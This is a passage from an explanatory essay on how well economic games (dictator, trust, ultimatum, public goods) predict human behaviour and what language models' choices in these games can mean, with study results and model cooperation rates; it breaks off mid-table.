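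The true correlation could be higher or lower than the published one. Measurement noise shrinks observed correlations, while journals' preference for positive results inflates published ones. An observed correlation of 0.14 implies a true correlation of 0.31 if the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.5 and 0.4, but an implausible 0.99 if they are 0.2 and 0.1. A researcher who attributes a weak correlation to noise therefore needs to measure the reliabilities rather than guess them.

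The 2015 version of the article lists 27 earlier studies. Eight found a relation, five found none, and 14 had mixed or weak results. One of the eight positive studies had 20 people registering library books in Munich, while two of the negative ones had 453 villagers in Sierra Leone and 413 in India. With 20 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.44 to be significant. If the real relation is weak, any significant result from such a small study will greatly exaggerate it.

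Benz and Meier provide some of the better evidence that games can predict behavior. Every semester, students at the University of Zurich decide at home whether to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund for students in financial difficulty and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Benz and Meier obtained the university's records of these decisions and ran an experiment in class with 99 of the students, who could divide 12 francs between themselves and the same two funds. The students did not know that anybody would compare their choices with the records.

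The amount students gave in class correlated at 0.28 with their average donation over the previous four semesters and at 0.40 with their average over the next four. In a second experiment, 83 other students could give to two charities with no connection to the university, and the amount they gave correlated at 0.26 with their earlier donations to the university funds and at 0.25 with their later ones. A habit of supporting those two funds therefore doesn't fully explain the correlation, though both experiments involved donations to good causes rather than to another student.

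In a 2005 study, Dean Karlan had 864 women in a Peruvian microcredit program play a trust game and a public-goods game, and then followed their loans. Benz and Meier report that the women who returned more in the trust game were more likely to repay their loans a year later. Contributions to the public good did not predict repayment. Women who sent more in the trust game were worse borrowers, which makes sense if sending money is partly a gamble. This is a good reason not to combine trust and trustworthiness in one score.

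In 2011 Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt reported that, among 114 fishermen in north-eastern Brazil, those who contributed more in a public-goods game used shrimp traps with larger holes and nets with a wider mesh. Larger openings let young animals escape, which preserves the stock for everyone. More patient fishermen also fished less intensively, so patience and concern for others both seem to matter for this kind of restraint.

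All three studies measured conduct outside the game that people kept up for months or years. Any one semester's donation, monthly payment or day's fishing may depend on luck, but much of the luck cancels out over time. This would explain why the games predicted these behaviors better than they predicted people's responses to a single request outside a laboratory. The explanation is only partial, because Karlan's public-goods game failed to predict the same repayments that the trust game predicted.

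In 2021 Sanchayan Banerjee, Matteo Galizzi and Rafael Hortala-Vallve compared the amounts people sent in the trust game with their survey answers, using a representative sample of about 1,050 people in the United Kingdom. People who sent more money were more likely to say that most people can be trusted. Glaeser and colleagues had found no such relation at Harvard, but their sample was much smaller and less varied. The British result gives some support to interpreting the amount sent as trust, but a survey answer is not evidence that somebody will trust a stranger when something is at stake.

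### Which conduct should a game predict?

Researchers have never agreed on what the games should predict, so it is hard to say what would count as a failure. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) describes how this protects the games from criticism. Defenders can say that a game was never meant to predict the behaviors it fails to predict, and they can usually find an analogy afterwards between the game and any behavior it does predict.

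Navarro-Martinez and Pirla read 52 articles from leading economics journals that used the games without any data from outside the laboratory, to find out which real-world settings researchers had in mind. Thirty-four of the articles named a setting to which the results might apply. Social and household life was the most common, in 32 percent of the 34, and charity came up in 21 percent. Some suggestions were unusual, such as a link between the trust game and people's choice of tattoos. A survey of experimental economists produced a similar list of settings, so researchers agree at least partly on where the games might apply.

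Researchers can also choose the behavior first and design the game to resemble it. Wang and Navarro-Martinez did this for donations to a charity collector. In three experiments with 440 people in Barcelona, they started with an ordinary dictator game for 5 euros and changed one feature at a time. A few days later, the participants walked through a university square where a woman with a bucket was collecting for a different charity.

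| Version of the game | Average gift | Correlation with donation in the square |
|---|---|---|
| Another student receives the gift | €1.38 | 0.21 |
| A charity receives it | €2.24 | about 0.18 |
| The giver has also earned the money | €1.34 | 0.58 |
| A collector also asks in person | €1.21 | 0.65 |

Replacing the student with a charity made the game look more like a donation but did not help. Most of the improvement came when participants had to earn the money by typing sequences of letters and numbers. People who gave nothing in the square had given an average of €1.96 to charity when the experimenters handed them the money. Many people seem willing to give away money they were handed but not money they earned. The further increase from asking in person was too small to distinguish from chance.

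A correlation of 0.65 is high for human behavior, but the last version of the game closely resembled the behavior it predicted. In both cases, a woman with a bucket asked for money for a well-known charity in almost the same words, so the second was nearly a repeat of the first. The added features did not improve predictions of whether participants clicked on links about volunteering in an email several weeks later. A game that closely resembles one situation may predict behavior in that situation well but reveal little about character in general.

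The result also limits how much of the weak correlation between the ordinary dictator game and donations can be explained by noise. If the last version and the donation in the square are the same test, a single donation has a reliability of about 0.65. If the ordinary game has a reliability of 0.5, its correlation with donations could be at most √(0.65 × 0.5), or about 0.57. The actual correlation was 0.21, which implies a true correlation of about 0.37. On these assumptions, the ordinary game measures something relevant to charity, but not most of what makes people donate to a collector.

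### Many acts instead of one

Another way to improve predictions is to keep the ordinary games but measure both play and daily conduct more often. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, had people play three games on seven occasions and recorded their helpful acts in daily life for 14 days. Choices in the games correlated weakly with single acts. The correlation rose substantially as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds of the games, and rose further when they used statistical methods that allow for measurement error.

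A standard formula shows why this works. If one measurement has a reliability of r, the average of k such measurements has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In the earlier example, a single game had a reliability of 0.5 and a single act had a reliability of 0.4. The average of seven games has a reliability of about 0.88, and the average of 14 acts has a reliability of about 0.90. If the true correlation is 0.5, using these averages raises the observed correlation from 0.22 to about 0.44. More measurements would bring it closer to 0.5 but never above it.

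This is the strongest evidence that the games measure a general tendency to help others, because the helpful acts were not copies of the games. However, participants reported their own acts, by going back over their day and describing what they did. Somebody who likes to appear generous could exaggerate in those reports and also give more in front of an experimenter. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez avoided this problem by having an assistant record what people did.

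The better predictions came from averaging several rounds, so a researcher who gives Ana only one dictator game does not get that benefit.

### Predicting a person, a group or the effect of a change

There is only weak evidence that game scores predict what a particular person will do. Suppose a researcher picks two people at random and guesses that the one with the higher game score will also be more generous outside the laboratory. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 means she is right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. At 0.40, the highest correlation in Benz and Meier's study, she is right about 63 percent of the time, and at 0.65 about 73 percent.

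Benz and Meier's first experiment would have been a good guide to the average amount students gave to the two funds outside the experiment. The 99 students gave an average of 9.46 francs in class, compared with 9.07 francs per semester before the experiment and 9.55 afterwards. The experiment was a poor guide to individual students, however. Those who had never donated in the previous four semesters gave an average of 8 francs in class.

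The close match was partly luck. Students who always gave the full 12 francs at home gave only about 87 percent of that in class, but the others gave more than expected, which roughly made up the difference. In Wang and Navarro-Martinez's experiments, the averages were further apart when the experimenters handed participants money that they could pass on to a charity. Only 15 percent of participants gave nothing then, but about half gave nothing in the square.

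Games can also help explain differences between groups. In a 2010 study of 49 groups that managed shared forests in the Bale region of Ethiopia, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld found that groups with more conditional cooperators, as measured in a public-goods game, managed their forests better. A group's score averages over many members, so it contains less noise than one person's. Conditional cooperators may also encourage each other, so their number would affect the group more than any one of them could.

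Economists often care less about averages than about the effect of a change, such as whether people give more when others can see them. For this purpose, the change only needs to have a similar effect inside and outside the laboratory. If being visible makes everyone give a dollar more in both places, an experiment will detect the effect even if the people who are generous in the game are not the ones who are generous elsewhere. Judd Kessler and Lise Vesterlund have argued that for most laboratory studies, the direction of such an effect needs to be the same outside the laboratory, but not its exact size.

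An effect may even be easiest to find where individual differences are hardest to predict. If nearly everyone responds to a change in the same way, the effect is obvious, but there is little variation to correlate with other measures.

A correct prediction about a group or a change is therefore no evidence that a score can be used to judge an individual. An employer who chose between Ana and Ben by having each play one dictator game would be relying on the kind of prediction with the weakest evidence.

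## How a language model is made to play, and what its answer could mean

A researcher who has a language model play one of these games makes several decisions that can change the model's score. Even a stable score can be interpreted in ways that wouldn't apply to a person's.

### One trial, step by step

In 2014, more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-shot games on tablets. In every game, each player earned 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. The payoffs for cooperating or defecting alone varied, which made 121 different games. For example, if a lone defector earned 12 points and a lone cooperator 2, the game was a prisoner's dilemma. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave the same games to Llama, Mistral and Qwen, three small models that anyone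 can download.

The text submitted to a model usually begins with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. Cera Palatsi and colleagues used a common default, "You are a helpful assistant". Even this short sentence assigns the model a role, whereas human participants aren't told to be helpful just before a game about helping others.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues first described the game using the festival's own instructions, but the models wrote chatty replies that took little account of the payoffs. The researchers then cut the background, stressed that the game had only one round, and replaced the festival's lottery tickets with money ("if you earn 8 points, you receive 80 euros"). They called the choices A and B, because words such as "cooperate" and "opponent" led the models to write about textbook games. The models also often defected to beat the other player, even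 when this left both players with fewer points, so the researchers added that only a player's own points counted. These changes are sensible, but the researchers made them in response to answers they considered wrong.

The program then generates an answer, and a setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects it. If a fragment of text has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature t is proportional to p^(1/t). At low temperatures the program nearly always picks the most likely fragment. Suppose a model answers a 10-dollar dictator game with a single number, and at temperature 1 it produces "5" in 80 percent of runs and "0" in the rest.

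| Temperature | Share of runs with "5" | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | $4.00 |
| 0.8 | 85% | $4.25 |
| 0.5 | 94% | $4.71 |
| close to 0 | 100% | $5.00 |

Lowering the temperature raises the average gift by a dollar, although the program and the prompt stay the same. If "0" were the more likely answer, a lower temperature would reduce the average instead. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, set the temperature at random in a large set of dictator games and found that at higher temperatures Llama models gave more and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave less.

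The researcher still has to extract a choice from the answer. Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared four ways of doing this, three of which used long answers generated at a temperature of 0.8. When they asked Llama for just a letter, its cooperation looked almost random across the 121 games. A pattern began to appear when they asked for a long answer and had Qwen find the choice in it. The pattern became clearer when the prompt also told Llama to compare the payoffs step by step. Finally, they had Qwen reject answers with faulty logic or arithmetic, and had Llama play those games again. Llama's cooperation rates then correlated at 0.89 with those of the festival visitors.

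Part of that match comes from the method. For the last two steps, the researchers chose the wordings that produced the most cooperation in games where cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Defecting in those games does suggest a misunderstanding, but high cooperation there is also the clearest feature of the human data. Llama's lower cooperation in games that reward a lone defector well is better evidence of a match, because the researchers didn't use it to choose the wordings. They also filtered out Llama's badly reasoned answers, while the human data presumably include choices by people who misread the payoffs.

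Filtering can remove most of the data. Ma kept only trials in which the model had calculated both players' payoffs correctly. One Llama model did so in 96 percent of trials and a small Qwen model in 5 percent, so the Qwen model's average gift is based on about one in twenty of its answers.

Finally, the researcher averages over runs. Cera Palatsi and colleagues ran each game 20 times, so a model that cooperated in 8 runs scored 0.4. With so few runs, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.11 in either direction.

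### What a human session has that this one lacks

Llama did not actually receive 80 euros. A person in a paid game must give up money to appear generous, but a model gives up nothing, so its response is closer to answering a questionnaire about an imaginary gift.

Paying a model real money would not solve the problem, because a model has no use for money. The selfish prediction describes what a person would do if they wanted only the money, but a model's "payoff" is a number in the prompt. A model that maximizes this number may only be solving the task as the text presents it, and a model that gives half of it away gives up nothing it could use.

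Usually nobody receives the money that a language model gives away in a game. When students contributed money in games with computers, Houser and Kurzban attributed the contributions to confusion, because nobody benefited from them. The comparison with models is imperfect, because the students knew they were playing with computers, while researchers tell the model that another person will receive the money. Researchers could at least make the recipient real, as in sessions with people, by paying someone the amount the model gives.

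The fourth difference is that repeated runs of one model do not sample a population. A hundred students provide evidence about students who did not take part, but a hundred runs of one model are like one subject answering a hundred times. If the model gives 5 dollars in 80 runs and nothing in 20, the standard error of its average gift is 20 cents. With 10,000 runs it would be 2 cents. This would be a very precise estimate of what one program does with one prompt, but it would not be evidence about other models.

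A model's answers often hardly vary between runs. In Bin Tareaf's public-goods game, one model contributed half of its endowment in nearly every run, and another contributed everything in nearly every run. Researchers can get more varied answers by changing the prompt, but the added variation then comes from the researchers. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, count their 32,400 observations as the equivalent of 450 human participants. All the observations came from three versions of one model, GPT-3.5, so they are not evidence about 450 independent players.

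### Three readings of an even split

Suppose a model gives 5 of 10 dollars to a stranger in nearly every run. It may be imitating a typical person. Because it was trained to predict human writing, it could continue a text about someone deciding how much of 10 dollars to give a stranger by writing what that person would probably do. The score would then be a prediction about people, and possibly an inaccurate one.

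The model may also be repeating a pattern from its training data. The dictator game is a famous experiment, and many textbooks and articles report that many people share equally. A model trained on these texts could answer "5" because that number often follows descriptions of the game, whatever the payoffs in the prompt.

The even split may instead show a tendency that would guide the model's own actions. The model would then also lean toward equal shares if a user asked it to divide a travel budget between two colleagues. The score measures something like prosociality only on this reading, and even then it doesn't show whether the model cares about the recipient.

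The readings can overlap, since a model could have acquired a real tendency to share equally from training on text about people who do. But they predict different responses to a change in the game. If the experimenter triples every dollar given, equal payoffs require a gift of $2.50, which leaves both players with $7.50. A model that repeats the famous result still gives $5, so the recipient gets $15. A model with a tendency toward equal payoffs gives $2.50, and a model that imitates people well gives whatever people give under these rules. To separate imitation from a tendency, a researcher could also ask the model what an average person would give. If its estimate is $3 but it gives $5, it is probably not imitating the average person.

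### Playing a part and predicting people

The first studies of models in these games were mostly about imitation. In 2023 John Horton had OpenAI's GPT-3 models choose between ways of dividing money as the dictator. In one choice, the dictator could take 600 and give the other player 300, or take 500 and give 700. Some prompts began with an instruction such as "You only care about your own payoff". The most advanced model followed these instructions, and when it had none, it always chose the option with the larger total. To reproduce the choices of real people, Horton needed a mixture of 52 percent selfish players, 32 percent who maximized the total and 15 percent who cared about fairness.

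In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared single choices by GPT-4 with single choices by people, and in most games the model's choices could pass for a person's. A model that always gives half in the dictator game can pass this test fairly easily, because about one person in six also gives half.

Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 roles such as a selfless philanthropist and a ruthless equities trader. In the dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model gave and cooperated more in altruistic and cooperative roles than in selfish and competitive ones. With no special role, it fell in between. This shows that the model could turn a description of character into suitable moves, but it reveals little about how the model would act without the description.

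Ma tested subtler roles. Each trial gave the model a random age, income, education and personality type, among other details. The game text also varied, and sometimes included a line such as "You and the other person are friends". Ma then checked whether these details changed the gift in the direction found in human studies. The largest Llama model matched the human direction on 10 of 14 factors, and GPT-4o matched it on only two. Most models' gifts clustered at zero and half of the money. Many people choose these amounts as well, but about 42 percent of the dictators in Engel's meta-analysis gave an amount other than nothing, half or everything. Ma concludes that a human-like identity does not make a model behave like a human.

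The failure is evidence that imitation does not fully explain these models' gifts, but it does not establish either of the other readings. A model could also give generously because it imitates people inaccurately, as kinder than they are. Ma cites a 2025 study by Valerio Capraro and colleagues in which GPT-4o overestimated how altruistic people are in the dictator game.

Other researchers use models to predict human play. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had Llama play 320 games with payoffs outside the festival's range, and registered its choices as predictions for future experiments with people. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions against existing data. They used one model to rate earlier participants on traits suggested by the research literature, and gave these ratings to another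 model that simulated new groups. For public-goods games, they took the learning data from 366 games and tested the predictions on 250 games with different rules and people.

A profile with one well-chosen trait predicted the spread of human results better than no profile or a general description of a person. Adding every available trait did not clearly improve the predictions further. Profiles from one family of games sometimes led to worse predictions about another family than using no profile. A model that succeeded in these studies would be useful for planning experiments. Its success would support only the first reading, because a model can predict how much strangers contribute without tending to contribute when it manages real money.

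### Does the model recognise the game?

Researchers have debated recall mainly over the naming game, in which paired players earn a reward for choosing the same name. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in 2025 that groups of models developed shared names without central direction, as groups of people do. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that models trained on accounts of such experiments would behave the same way. To test whether models recognized the game, they showed models the prompt and asked whether it described a coordination game and whether the players would settle on one answer.

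*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that a model can recognise a game and still respond to the prompt as written. This seems right, since an economist who recognises the dictator game can still decide for herself what to give. A model that recognises a game may be able to recall an answer, but a researcher needs to change the game to find out whether recall explains the choice.

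Some researchers infer from the way models play that the models are not just repeating what they have read. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of prisoner's dilemma tournaments, points to the novelty of many situations, the different styles of models that had presumably read the same literature, and the reasons the models wrote for their moves. Cera Palatsi and colleagues also mention new payoffs and differences between models. New payoffs rule out copying an exact published result, but a model can apply a textbook rule to numbers it has never seen. Differences between models may come from later training. Written reasons are also weak evidence because, as Ma warns, a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

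Bin Tareaf ran a more direct test, using an ultimatum game for 100 points. People often reject offers below about a third in this game. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points. A responder who follows the payoffs should now reject 33 or 37 points, while one who repeats the familiar human pattern should accept them. Each of twelve models faced the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points, under both the old and new rules.

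| Lowest offer the model accepted under the new rules | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to 40, as the payoffs require | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| First appeared near the human level | 1 |
| No clear minimum | 3 |

Qwen3-32B, the model near the human level, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although it would have received 40 points by refusing. The recall explanation predicts this pattern. The model that followed the payoffs was the only one trained to reason before answering. Most of the others fit neither explanation. One accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40.

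All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the strongest models of 2026 may do much better. The result also concerns the ultimatum game, and a model could recall one famous result but not another. A comparable test for the dictator game would triple each dollar given. But passing would only show that a model responds to the payoffs. To support the third reading, researchers need to see similar choices in tasks where the model acts for somebody and the prompt does not resemble an experiment.

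### Whose money is it?

A researcher also has to decide what counts as a good score. People in the dictator game give an average of 28.3 percent, so a model that gives £5 of £10 is far too generous if the goal is to match people, but right if the goal is to do what people consider most appropriate. If the money belongs to a user who asked the model to look after it, the right gift depends on what the user wants and may well be nothing.

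Ma points out that most dictator game experiments took place in rich Western countries, which also produced a disproportionate share of models' training text. A model could therefore match the published average and still be a poor guide to how people share in most of the world.

The user's interests matter because people increasingly have models negotiate contracts and buy supplies for them. This trend partly motivated *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a comparison of 25 models in 38 games. Niszczota and Antoniou studied what people expect when a model decides for someone. About half of their British raters judged a person who divided £10 with somebody else, and the rest judged a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

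Both groups considered the equal split most appropriate, but they rated eight of the eleven possible divisions lower when a model made them. The largest gap was 0.21, on a scale from −1 to 1, for a gift of £4. The equal split scored 0.20 lower, so participants probably objected in part to delegating the decision at all.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than from a person. But they were more accepting of rejections when a model offered the other side more than half, such as £8 of £10, leaving its user with £2. They had no general objection to a model rejecting offers on a person's behalf.

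Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people want models to be neither stingy nor too generous with a user's money. The evidence that people object to too much generosity is indirect, because the Americans judged the rejection and not the offer. When the British raters judged gifts directly, they rated gifts of £6 and £7 lower from a model than from a person, but not gifts of £8 or more. Nearly twice as many considered giving away all £10 the most appropriate choice for a model as for a person. People's behavior may also differ from what they approve of. In a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, people were less likely to reject generous offers from an AI system than from a person.

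In the usual prompt, the 10 dollars belong to the model, so its answer doesn't show how it would treat a user's money. A researcher who wants to test that should say in the prompt that the money belongs to the user and what the user has asked the model to do with it.

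## What language models do in the games

Language models differ widely in how they play. In one set of cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 percent. The results also go out of date quickly. The newest models in the studies below are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which researchers had tested by April 2026, so the figures don't cover models released since then.

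### Gifts and offers

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) had ten models play as dictators and as ultimatum proposers. It took its instructions from a 2011 ultimatum experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues in northeast India, where villagers divided sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of work at local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and asked each model 150 times in every condition.

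The instructions include an argument for a low offer, based on how both players would act if they were selfish. The villagers who received these instructions offered 19 percent on average, about half of what proposers usually offer. The table shows the models' average offers for stakes up to 20,000 rupees.

| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more than it gave as dictator |
|---|---|---|
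| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Villagers | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

In the ultimatum game, a proposer who fears rejection has a reason to offer at least as much as she would give as a dictator, but five of the ten models offered less. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five failed to distinguish a game with retaliation from one without it. The wording may also have contributed, because the ultimatum instructions contain a longer argument for a low offer than the dictator instructions do. A model that mostly follows the prompt would then give less in the ultimatum game.

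A model can come close to the villagers' average offer without responding to stakes and wealth as they did. The villagers offered smaller shares when the stakes were higher. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share fell steadily as the stakes grew, and its offers were tiny even at the lowest stakes. Claude Opus 4.1's average offer was within one point of the human average, but its offers rose and fell irregularly as the stakes grew. Most models also offered less when the prompt told them they already had 493 rupees, while initial wealth made no significant difference to the villagers' offers.

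Language models' average choices often differ from people's. Bin Tareaf compared twelve small models with human averages from meta-analyses. With a margin of 5 percentage points, none matched people's average gift of 28 percent in the dictator game, and only one matched their average offer of 40 percent in the ultimatum game.

### Sending and returning

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (now Gemini) play the trust game between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points. The sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12, and the receiver got three times that amount. The human comparison data came from an earlier experiment with 82 women.

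In the one-shot game, the chatbots and the women all sent about half of their points. As receivers, the chatbots returned 23 to 32 percent of everything they held, compared with 17 percent for the women. These percentages are lower than the return ratios because the receiver's holdings include her own 12 points. If the sender passes on 8 points, the receiver holds 36. Returning 17 percent of that gives the sender about 6 points, a loss of 2, while returning 23 to 32 percent gives the sender between 8 and 12. The corresponding return ratios are about 0.26 for the women and 0.35 to 0.48 for the chatbots.

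The match in the amount sent is less impressive than it looks, because Ou and colleagues had each chatbot play against itself. The same program chose both the transfer and the return, so there was no other player to trust. Each request covered 30 one-shot games, so the 600 to 700 games per chatbot were far from independent. The women's choices also varied about twice as much as those of any one chatbot.

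In a six-round version of the game, when a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. For the same increase, chatbots with no assigned role changed their next transfer by between −2.3 and +0.3 points. The chatbots' play therefore depended very little on the previous round, which people use to learn whether a partner deserves their trust.

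These chatbots are now old, so the results are mainly useful as an early example of a pattern that also appears in newer tests. A model's opening move may look human because half is a common choice. For its later moves to look human, the model must also respond to its partner's behavior as a person would.

### What a model expects other people to return

Yan and colleagues used a less direct method to measure what they call the trustworthiness of 20 models. They asked each model to imagine being a behavioral economics researcher, showed it what five earlier receivers had returned, and asked what fraction the next receiver would return. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked each model this question repeatedly, using each answer to determine the next set of examples.

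A chain might start from a return ratio of 0.9. A computer simulates five receivers who are given 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 dollars and return each dollar with a probability of 0.9. It shows the model the five results, and the model predicts a return ratio of, say, 0.80 for the next receiver. The computer then simulates five new receivers who return each dollar with a probability of 0.80, the model makes another prediction, and so on for 30 steps.

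The purpose of the chain is to wash out the examples and leave only the model's own expectation. Yan and colleagues describe this with a Beta-Binomial model. The Binomial part is the assumption that each dollar comes back with the same probability. The Beta part describes the model's prior, its beliefs before it sees any examples, with two numbers, α and β. They work as if the model had already seen α dollars returned and β dollars kept. After it sees R of 75 dollars returned, its best prediction is

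(α + R) / (α + β + 75).

Suppose α is 6.3 and β is 10.7, which gives about the same average and spread as the human benchmark. Without any evidence, the model's average prediction is then a return ratio of about 0.37. In a chain that starts at 0.9, the average prediction is (6.3 + 67.5) / 92, or 0.80, after one step, 0.72 after two, 0.44 after ten and 0.38 after twenty. Each step moves the average closer to 0.37, so the starting value has less and less effect. Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains per model from nine starting values, and the chains typically settled within 20 steps.

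The settled answers reproduce the whole prior only if the model draws each answer at random from its updated beliefs. If it gives its best prediction each time, as in the formula, the answers have the right average but are too close together, with a standard deviation in this example of about 0.08 instead of 0.11. It is unclear which description fits a language model better, so comparing averages is safer than comparing whole distributions.

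GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the distribution of human return ratios. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people make, and the predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around two values. The human distribution comes from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, so GPT-4.1 probably matched the distribution of average returns across experiments rather than that of individual receivers' returns.

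The prompt has GPT-5.2 predict what another player will return. Its low number shows that it expected stingy receivers, but does not show how much it would return itself. Ana, for example, might correctly expect strangers to return 37 percent and return half herself, while a swindler might make the same correct prediction and return nothing. For people, this expectation helps explain how much a sender risks.

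Yan and colleagues checked whether the expectation predicts a model's own returns, but only for GPT-4.1. They showed it one past interaction, had it play as the receiver, and tried to predict its choices using the formula with three priors.

| Prior used for the prediction | Correlation with GPT-4.1's returns | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Every return ratio equally likely | 0.79 | 0.161 |
| Human distribution | 0.82 | 0.127 |
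| GPT-4.1's own, taken from the chains | 0.82 | 0.119 |

A prior that contains no information about GPT-4.1 gives a correlation of 0.79, so most of the predictive success comes from the one interaction in the prompt, which GPT-4.1 seems to have roughly followed. Using GPT-4.1's own prior reduces the typical error by about a quarter, but using the human prior reduces it by nearly as much. These results are weak evidence that the chains reveal anything about how GPT-4.1 behaves when it holds the money.

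GPT-4.1's predictions also changed with the description of the sender. It predicted that a receiver would return about 18 percent to a sender described as cold and incompetent, 20 percent to one described as cold but competent, 35 percent to one described as warm but incompetent, and 45 percent to one described as both warm and competent. Yan and colleagues suggest that these differences may reflect how people judge each other, but they did not test people with the same descriptions.

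### Cooperation over several rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 51,906 trials, most of them ten rounds long. The prompts gave the number of rounds and the full history of play. The cooperation rate is an average over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games.

Sixteen models, most of them smaller, played each other and a set of fixed computer strategies, such as tit for tat and constant defection, with up to five trials per pairing. The nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once each, and account for 8 percent of the trials. The two groups are therefore best examined separately. The table lists models from three developers.

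| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Opus 4.5 70.4%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

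Cooperation fell from one generation to the next among OpenAI's smaller models and rose among Google's. It also fell among OpenAI's even smaller Nano models, from 15.1 percent for GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. These changes are large, and the models faced the same conditions. Neither trend held among the larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. The rates for these four larger models are rough because each comes from 56 to 90 trials, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

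The article describes some of the changes misleadingly. It warns that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. By the article's own figures, the defection rate less than doubles, from about 50 to 94 percent. The number 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by that of GPT-5 Nano. Such ratios become very large when the denominator is close to zero.

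A model's cooperation rate also depends on its partners. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93 percent of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5 percent of rounds after its partner had defected. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 69 and 5 percent. But Opus's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72 percent of the time, and Haiku's only 50 percent. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to them at the same rates as before, it would have cooperated in about 51 percent of rounds after the first instead of 37 percent, closing nearly half of its gap with Opus.

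This calculation favors Haiku, since some of its partners may have defected because Haiku had. Still, it shows that the study's design explains part of the gap between Anthropic's small and large models. Different partners cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's score, because it cooperated only 2 percent of the time even after a partner had cooperated.

The article's human benchmark is an average cooperation rate of 37 percent in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Opus's 71.5 percent comes from repeated games, in which even a selfish player may cooperate to keep a partner cooperating, so one cannot conclude from the two rates that Opus is more cooperative than people. Mutual cooperation was also not the best joint strategy in every game. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, but two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 points each, because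 a lone defector earned 7 and a lone cooperator nothing.

According to the same article, the developer is the best predictor of how a model cooperates, but models from one developer can still score very differently. Anthropic's four large models are within 2.5 percentage points of each other, while OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5 to 53.7 percent. Bin Tareaf found even larger differences within Alibaba's Qwen family. In his repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-4B never cooperated and Qwen3-8B always did. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated 7 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size, always cooperated.

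### The last round

Cooperating in the last round of a repeated game is better evidence of a social preference than cooperating earlier, at least in a player who understands the game, because there is no future cooperation left to protect. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that models differed most in the last round.

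| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
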